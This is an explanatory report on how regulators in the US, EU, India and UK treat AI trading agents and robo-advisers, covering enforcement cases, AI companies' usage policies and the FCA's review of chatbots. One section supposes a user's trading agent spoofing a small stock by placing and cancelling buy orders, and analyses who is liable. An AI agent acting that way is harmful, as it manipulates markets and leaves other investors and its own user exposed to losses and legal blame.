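The SEC does not appear to have replied to the letter in public, though it may have done so privately. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports no answer by August 13, two weeks after the deadline. The post notes that the SEC can ignore such a letter, that none of the signers led a committee, and that agencies often answer members of the minority party late or privately.

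### Whether existing rules are enough

Atkins had already given a general answer in May, when he said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (Regulatory Compliance Watch, *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*). He also promised not to dictate which models firms use. In the speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he praised the SEC's handling of electronic trading in the late 1990s, when it gave new systems room to develop.

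The case for relying on existing rules is stronger than the brokers' terms suggest. The Market Access Rule covers every order a broker sends to an exchange, so Robinhood has to check the size and price of Ana's agent's orders whether or not it supervises the agent. A broker also can't escape its duties by contract, because section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules. New rules written for today's agents could also be out of date within a year.

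But the Market Access Rule protects the market and the broker from bad orders, and does little to protect Ana from a bad strategy. An agent could lose half her money in a hundred sensibly sized trades without triggering it. Regulation Best Interest doesn't help her if, as the brokers maintain, the agent makes no recommendations. Atkins's principle doesn't settle the matter either, as elmerdata.ai argues. It clearly covers Public, which supplies both the agent and the account, but when Ana connects ChatGPT to Robinhood, the broker, the AI company and Ana each do part of the deploying. Securities regulation also mostly doesn't cover developers, as the lawmakers' letter points out.

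The 1990s precedent supports both sides. The SEC treated electronic trading flexibly at first, then adopted a written rule, Regulation ATS, in 1998. Brokers kept offering unchecked access to exchanges until the Market Access Rule stopped it twelve years later, and Knight failed the year after that rule took effect.

In February 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued a circular on algorithms used by retail investors, with requirements phased in fully by April 2026. Each algorithm's orders must carry an identifier issued by the exchange, so the exchange can shut down one algorithm without stopping the others. Brokers are responsible for the algorithms they offer, and outside providers act as the brokers' agents and must register with the exchange. Customers who write their own algorithms must also register them if they send more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges.

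SEBI also separates algorithms whose logic the user can see from those whose logic is hidden. The provider of a hidden algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a report on the strategy. A language model that picks shares would probably count as hidden, which would give SEBI authority over its provider. It is unclear whether any American regulator has similar authority over developers. The speed threshold would still miss most such agents because they trade too slowly, though an agent that trades only twice a day can also lose money.

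An American version could be simpler. It could require brokers to tag agents' orders, offer a daily loss limit that is on by default, and keep the instructions behind each trade. These rules would address several of the lawmakers' questions and give auditors records for comparing agents. They would not require deciding whether an agent is giving advice, which is the question most likely to take years in court.

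### Who answers for a manipulative trade

Suppose Ana's agent holds 500 shares of a tiny company. It posts large orders to buy more, which raises the price, then sells its 500 shares and cancels the buy orders. Robinhood's list of functions includes placing and cancelling orders, so an agent could do this, though only on a small scale.

If Ana asked her agent to spoof, she is responsible, even though the agent placed the orders. If she asked only for good returns, the case against her is harder to make under American law, because spoofing requires an intention to cancel the orders and she had none. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, think it is unclear who, if anyone, would have the required state of mind. They add that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, but that it is uncertain how those cases would apply to a system acting on its own logic.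 Ana would be in a weaker position in the EU, where the test is mostly the effect on the market.

The Husch Blackwell lawyers read Robinhood's terms, under which customers assume all risk, as suggesting that the customer is responsible even for regulatory and criminal violations. The employee test agreement explicitly makes testers responsible for spoofing or wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity) by the agent, whether or not they intended it. A contract can determine whether a broker or its customer pays for losses, but it can't bind a regulator or prosecutor, or create intent that the customer never had.

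Brokers must supervise trading in their customers' accounts and watch for manipulation, and FINRA disciplines those that miss it. If Robinhood's surveillance flagged the pattern in Ana's account and nobody followed it up, a regulator could penalise Robinhood for that failure without proving what Ana or the agent intended. If Robinhood warned Ana and she left the agent running, her own legal position would be much worse.

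The AI company is the hardest to hold liable, because the SEC would have to show that it acted as a broker or adviser, or that it knowingly helped. A company that markets a model for picking shares faces more risk here than one whose general-purpose chatbot a customer used for trading. The Husch Blackwell lawyers expect developers, platforms and users to dispute responsibility for years unless Congress steps in, much as happened with crypto.

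For now, regulators would probably start with Ana, whose name is on the account, and with the broker that had a duty to watch it. The people who bought her 500 shares at the inflated price are unlikely to recover anything, because the sums are too small to sue over.

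## Rules on automated advice and how they are enforced

Every order in a portfolio can pass pre-trade controls even if the portfolio is wrong for the client. Suitability is covered by the rules on advice, which bind robo-advisers because they recommend what to buy. These rules strictly require firms to know their clients and tell them the truth, but most do not require firms to check whether they treat some clients worse than others.

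### What a robo-adviser owes its client

An American robo-adviser normally registers with the SEC as an investment adviser, which makes it a fiduciary. It must make a reasonable inquiry into each client's finances and goals and give advice in the client's best interest. It must also eliminate its conflicts of interest or fully disclose them, which was the duty at issue in the Schwab and Ally cases. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff advised robo-advisers to test their code before and after launch and to check that their questionnaires collect enough information to support the advice.

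Regulation Best Interest, the US rule for brokers who make recommendations, lists the facts that make up a customer's profile. The list includes finances, goals, experience, risk tolerance and age, but not sex. Brokers can therefore use age openly.

In the EU, a firm must obtain enough information to judge whether a portfolio fits the client's goals and ability to bear losses, and whether the client has the experience and knowledge to understand the risks. Automation does not reduce the firm's responsibility, so a bank that licenses a portfolio algorithm is still responsible for the advice. The firm must also ensure that its risk-profiling tools are fit for purpose, and find and mitigate their limitations. A questionnaire whose scores change sharply when the answers appear in a different order, like the Chinese robo-adviser's, would be hard to defend under that rule.

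The UK has similar suitability rules and, since July 2023, the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must monitor those outcomes closely enough to see whether one group of customers does worse than another with the same product. Under the FCA's guidance, these groups include customers who share a protected characteristic. The firm's board must review the results at least once a year.

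| Regime | Main duty | Must the firm compare groups of clients? |
|---|---|---|
| US fiduciary duty | Advice in the client's best interest | No |
| Regulation Best Interest | Recommendations in the customer's best interest | No |
| EU suitability rules | Advice that fits the client, from reliable tools | No |
| UK Consumer Duty | Good outcomes for retail customers | Yes, by a method the firm chooses |

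The Consumer Duty comes closest to requiring a fairness audit, but it sets no sample size or tolerance. Suppose a firm has 150 men and 150 women as clients, and the percentage of each client's portfolio held in stocks has a standard deviation of 20 points. A comparison of the two groups could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.5 points or more. The firm could truthfully tell its board that it had found no difference while a smaller gap persisted for years.

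Suitability rules can miss unequal treatment of men and women because they judge advice one client at a time. If a model recommends 60% in stocks for men and 58.2% for otherwise identical women, both portfolios probably suit the clients who hold them. Each client's file passes, and the difference appears only in a comparison of thousands of files. But a larger error can break the rules. If a woman states a high tolerance for loss and the model gives her a cautious portfolio because of her sex, the firm is in breach because the advice does not fit what she told it, and the breach would be the same if the model had made that mistake with everyone.

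### Why the EU AI Act treats credit differently

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for permitted systems on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes judging a person's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance, but not investment advice. Once the high-risk duties apply, developers of credit-scoring models will have to examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it, while developers of robo-advisers will not. Chatbot advisers, like other chatbots, still have to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system.

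The distinction exists because a bad credit score can shut a person out of housing or other essentials, while a client with a poor portfolio still has investments and can move them. This reasoning is reasonable for a single decision but less convincing over a lifetime. Over 40 years, a slightly more expensive fund can easily harm a client more than one refused loan, and she is less likely to notice. The Commission can add uses to the list. Until it adds this one, a broker that runs both kinds of model in one app will have to check its margin-loan model for bias under the Act, but not the model that chooses investments.

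### Advice on retirement accounts

A separate US law for retirement accounts generally forbids advisers to give advice that increases their own pay unless they meet the terms of an exemption. In 2024 the Labor Department adopted a rule that would have made more people fiduciaries, including many who give one-off advice on moving a workplace pension, but two federal courts in Texas put it on hold before it took effect. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Robo-Advisors*, a page of news headlines, the rule ended in March 2026 and the department was withdrawing guidance that discusses firms' use of computer models.

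The withdrawal could matter to robo-advisers because the department's main exemption for advisers, from 2020, excluded advice that comes solely from a website with no human involved. The 2024 package would have let purely automated services use the exemption. If the 2020 version is back in force, those services need another way to comply.

Congress created an exemption for computer models in 2006. An independent expert must certify that the model uses accepted investment theory and does not inappropriately favour products that earn the adviser more. A material change to the model requires a new certificate, and an independent auditor must review the arrangement every year. This is the closest American law comes to the conflict-of-interest tests described earlier, although a firm whose pay does not depend on its advice can operate without the exemption. The certificate covers bias towards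 the firm and its products, but the expert does not have to compare the model's advice to men and women.

### How breaches come to light

Examinations are the most systematic way to enforce these rules. SEC examiners can demand a firm's records, question its staff and compare how its software works with what it tells clients. In 2021, SEC staff reported that nearly all the automated advisers they had examined received a letter listing deficiencies. Many had no procedures for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended, and some used questionnaires that collected only a few facts about the client.

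But the SEC has recently examined only about one in ten registered advisers each year. If it chose them at random, a firm would have a 59% chance of going five years without an examination (0.9⁵). It focuses on firms it considers risky, so the chance is probably higher for a small firm with no complaints against it.

Complaints work best for faults a client can see, such as a missing tax deduction or an unexplained fee. They are likely to miss most discrimination in advice, however common it is, because a client sees only her own portfolio and cannot tell that a man with the same finances would have received a different one.

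A whistleblower inside the firm may know about a failed test that no client or examiner has seen. If a whistleblower's information leads to a successful case with sanctions over $1 million, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Most robo-adviser cases have been too small to qualify.

When examiners find a fault, they usually send a deficiency letter, and the firm corrects the problem without any public record. They refer serious cases to the enforcement division, which investigates and normally settles. The settlement order sets out the findings, the penalty and any further duties, such as notifying clients. Published orders therefore show only a small part of what examiners find.

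Clients have few remedies of their own. In the United States, they generally can't sue for damages under the Investment Advisers Act, though they may have claims under their contract or state law. British clients can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a regulated firm to pay compensation.

### Five cases against robo-advisers

The SEC (2018) brought its first two cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. One concerned Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting, the practice of selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's tax bill. The client loses that year's tax benefit if she buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days, which is called a wash sale. From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), its software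 did not monitor for them, and they occurred in at least 31% of enrolled accounts.

Wealthfront replied that the effect was small. Wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses it harvested between 2014 and 2016, reducing the average client's yearly benefit from 5.8% to 5.67%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*. That average includes unaffected clients. If 31% of accounts had wash sales and all accounts were the same size, the affected clients lost about 7.4% of their harvested losses (2.3 / 0.31), which would reduce their benefit to about 5.4%. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different periods and a wash sale postpones a tax loss instead of eliminating it. An auditor could have found the fault without reading any code by searching the trading records for repurchases within 30 days of each sale at a loss.

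The firm had also paid bloggers about $97,000 for bringing in new clients without the required disclosures, and had reposted praise on Twitter from its own employees and investors without disclosing their interest. It paid a $250,000 penalty and had to send every client a copy of the order.

The other case concerned Hedgeable, a much smaller firm, which claimed in a published comparison that its clients had earned far more than those of two rivals. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) found that the comparison counted 22 client accounts for 2014 and 38 for 2015, and left out 1,104 others. Hedgeable had included only accounts open for the whole year, and clients who stay that long are likely to be the ones who did well. It also presented two-year returns as yearly ones. Correcting that error cuts its claimed lead from 4.73 percentage points a year to about 2.34, without adjusting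 for the excluded accounts.

A fairness audit can make the same mistake as Hedgeable. If women leave a service after bad advice and the auditor examines only clients who stayed all year, the audit will overstate how well women did. The auditor also needs records of closed accounts. Hedgeable could not produce the data behind its figures, and it paid $80,000 while winding down its business.

Betterment, one of the largest American robo-advisers, paid $9 million in April 2023 to settle a second case about tax-loss harvesting. The SEC found that Betterment had switched from checking for losses every day to every other day without telling clients. It had also failed to disclose a programming limit that affected some clients, and two coding errors had stopped it from harvesting losses for others. Together, these failures cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in possible tax benefits,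 or roughly $160 each.

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two firms over false claims about AI. Delphia had told investors that its models used clients' own data, such as their social media and spending, to choose investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data, but kept making similar claims in its marketing until 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim.

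| Firm | What it misstated or left out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront (2018) | Whether it monitored accounts for wash sales | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable (2018) | How its clients' returns compared with rivals' | $80,000 |
| Betterment (2023) | How often, and for whom, it harvested losses | $9 million |
| Delphia (2024) | Whether its models used clients' data | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (2024) | What its AI was and could do | $175,000 |

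All five settled without admitting or denying the findings. None of their orders, nor those against Schwab and Ally, were for discriminatory advice. Even the Betterment case was about disclosure, although the company's faults harmed some clients and not others.

This is partly because American investment law has no general ban on discrimination to enforce. Misstatements are also much easier to prove. The SEC needs the sentence on the website and evidence of what the software did. It does not have to show intent, because negligence is enough for the main fraud charge against an adviser, according to both 2018 orders.

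The same law could apply to false claims of fairness. Under the SEC's current marketing rule, an adviser must have a reasonable basis for believing that it can support any material factual claim on demand. A robo-adviser that advertised its model as free of gender bias after testing 30 pairs of clients would risk breaking this rule, because so small a test usually misses a 2-point gap. A firm that says nothing about bias avoids that risk, so the rule discourages false assurances but gives firms no reason to test.

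### What the SEC told advisers about AI in 2026

Under the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026, examiners reviewing advisers' automated tools would check whether a firm's claims about its technology were accurate, whether its controls matched its disclosures, and whether its algorithms gave advice consistent with clients' profiles. The priorities single out older and retail investors as people to whom firms owe these obligations, but they do not mention comparing groups of clients.

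In May 2026, Atkins said that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy, which fits this approach. The examiners' check against clients' profiles is the most useful one for a fairness auditor. If an examiner found that a model overrode women's stated risk tolerance, they could cite it as a failure of care without needing a discrimination rule.

### What the AI companies' own policies forbid

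If Ana asks ChatGPT for a portfolio, none of these duties clearly applies to OpenAI, and only the company's own rules mention requests like hers.

| Company and policy date | Financial clause |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No tailored advice that requires a licence without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional, and no automated high-stakes financial decisions without human review |
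| Anthropic, September 2025 | For consumer products that give investment advice, a qualified professional must review the output and the business must disclose its use of AI |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as finance without human supervision, and no deceptive claims of financial expertise |

Companies revise their usage policies often, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the version in force during the test. OpenAI's earlier version named financial advice directly. The 2025 version gives only legal and medical advice as examples, so it is less clear when the policy covers a portfolio recommendation.

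The policies mainly restrict what customers do with a model and don't guarantee how the model will answer. A company that builds a robo-adviser on Claude must arrange for a professional to review the advice. Someone who asks the Claude app where to put $20,000 is not providing a service to anyone, so nobody has to review the answer. When news reports suggested that the 2025 policy would stop ChatGPT from giving legal and health advice, OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

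The companies also enforce the rules themselves. They use automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, and can warn a customer or close an account. Their published reports on misuse mostly concern fraud, hacking and influence campaigns. Closing an account does not compensate a saver who lost money on bad advice, and no outside body checks how often the companies enforce the financial clauses.

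In the audits already described, the models usually gave a tailored recommendation without involving a professional. Of the seven chatbots Cude and colleagues tested, only Gemini declined to give one. This doesn't prove that anyone broke a policy, since the researchers were not advising real clients.

An auditor can send the model a few hundred ordinary requests and count how many answers recommend specific amounts, state the model's limits or suggest a professional. If 60 of 200 answers state the limits, the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. The auditor should also repeat the count with matched profiles, since a model that adds a warning more often for women could discourage them from investing even if it recommends the same portfolio to everyone.

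### The UK's review of general-purpose chatbots

British regulators have examined this gap more closely than most. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a departing senior official, to review how AI might change retail finance by 2030. The review followed MPs' criticism of regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found a large unmet need for help with money. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. About 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. AI could help many people who would never pay an adviser, and a rule that made chatbots refuse their questions would remove that help.

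The review concluded that the overall framework is sound, because rules about outcomes, such as the Consumer Duty, can apply to new technology. It was less confident about the perimeter, the boundary between activities that do and don't need the FCA's permission. British law regulates activities regardless of who carries them out, but its tests are hard to apply to a conversation that moves from explaining what a bond is to suggesting which fund to buy. Mills also warned that AI companies may adopt subscription tiers, referral payments and paid placement. Their chatbots could then act much like regulated advisers, with similar conflicts of interest, before oversight catches up.

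The first of Mills's seven main recommendations was that the FCA should consider reviewing general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, which means by early January 2027. The review would cover how people use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and where existing rules leave gaps. The FCA would then choose between rewriting its guidance, recommending that the government change the regulatory perimeter, and leaving things as they are. For the longer term, Mills suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers, including direct use of a regime that lets the Treasury regulate specific activities without requiring full authorisation.

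The FCA responded on October 19. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, said it was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). She asked the companies behind general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice, but the FCA set no deadline. It also published examples of good practice for regulated firms, including testing results across customer groups, but these add no new requirements.

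The FCA's surveys show why it wants the disclaimers. In July it surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI to help, and EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In April the FCA gave 5,026 consumers a scenario in which a general-purpose tool gave investment advice, and only 40% knew that there was no formal route to compensation.

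Disclaimers might correct that belief, and the FCA could check whether they do before relying on them. If an AI company showed the warning to a random half of a test group, about 390 people in each half would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who know they have no recourse. But people who understand the warning still get the same portfolio, and they wouldn't learn from it if the model recommended less stock to women.

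### Why the FCA is not seeking new law

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. It argues that existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks, and that principles, unlike detailed rules, leave firms room to adapt to a fast-moving technology. It also considers this the best way to support growth and competitiveness. In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive made a similar point about AI evolving faster than traditional regulation (Rathi, 2026). When the FCA introduced the review, it stressed that the review would not change its regulatory approach.

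Rusu said the answer on chatbots was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear, according to *FCA* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Professional Adviser. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told the magazine that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite its risks (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

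The argument about speed works well against rules that name particular models or techniques. It is weaker on the regulatory perimeter, because who must answer for advice does not change with each new model. Woodroffe also made the statement before the end of the period Mills had proposed for the review. Mills had wanted the evidence to determine whether the FCA should ask the government to change the law.

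### The critics' case

Before the review, Omar Salem, a commentator on City regulation, argued in *The FCA's refusal to regulate AI* (2025) that refusing to write AI rules leaves firms to deal with the problem. He accepts that AI offers many opportunities but thinks it also poses its own risks, so a promise of no new rules will eventually prove unrealistic. A firm has to decide for itself how large a gap between men and women the Consumer Duty allows, and may learn years later that the FCA disagrees. But if the rules were detailed, firms might test only what they listed.

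Some critics dispute whether chatbots are outside the regulatory perimeter. Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal, a law firm, tested the FCA's position by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) argues that the position deserves serious scrutiny but acknowledges legal complications. The hardest question is probably whether an AI company gives investment advice "by way of business" when it sells a subscription that also covers recipes and homework. Giving regulated advice without permission is a crime in the UK. If Fatchett is right, the FCA might be able to settle the matter through guidance, without a new law.

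Regulated firms object that they compete under stricter rules. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and advisers, welcomed the plan to reconsider the regulatory perimeter and called for a level playing field, Investment International reported. Under a recent regime called targeted support, a firm needs permission to make a suggestion to a group of customers with similar circumstances, while a general-purpose chatbot can make a personal suggestion without permission. According to EconoTimes, the FCA thinks tools built specifically for financial advice would probably be regulated, so a company that designs and tests a chatbot for this purpose would take on more duties than one whose chatbot gives advice incidentally.

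The consumer group Which? is concerned about AI agents making choices for consumers. Under existing law, consumers are expected to take some care, which makes little sense if they never saw the decision. Which? also warns that people who refuse to share their data could face a new disadvantage. These people matter to an auditor because a model with less information about them relies more on guesswork.

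The critics' case is strongest on accountability. An AI company can use a disclaimer to warn people that nobody will compensate them, yet have no duty to find out whether its advice is worse for some of them. Requiring full authorisation for every chatbot would probably make companies block financial questions, which would hurt people without an adviser. A narrower duty, under the regime for specific activities that Mills describes, could require the largest providers to test their financial answers across groups and publish the results.

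Discrimination law may already cover more automated advice than financial regulation does. The *Equality Act 2010* applies to services to the public whether or not the FCA regulates them, so a chatbot that gave a woman worse advice because of her sex could probably breach the Act, though enforcing it against a foreign provider would be difficult. She would first have to find out what the chatbot tells men, and the only practical way to do that is a matched-profile test, which compares the advice given to profiles that differ only in sex.
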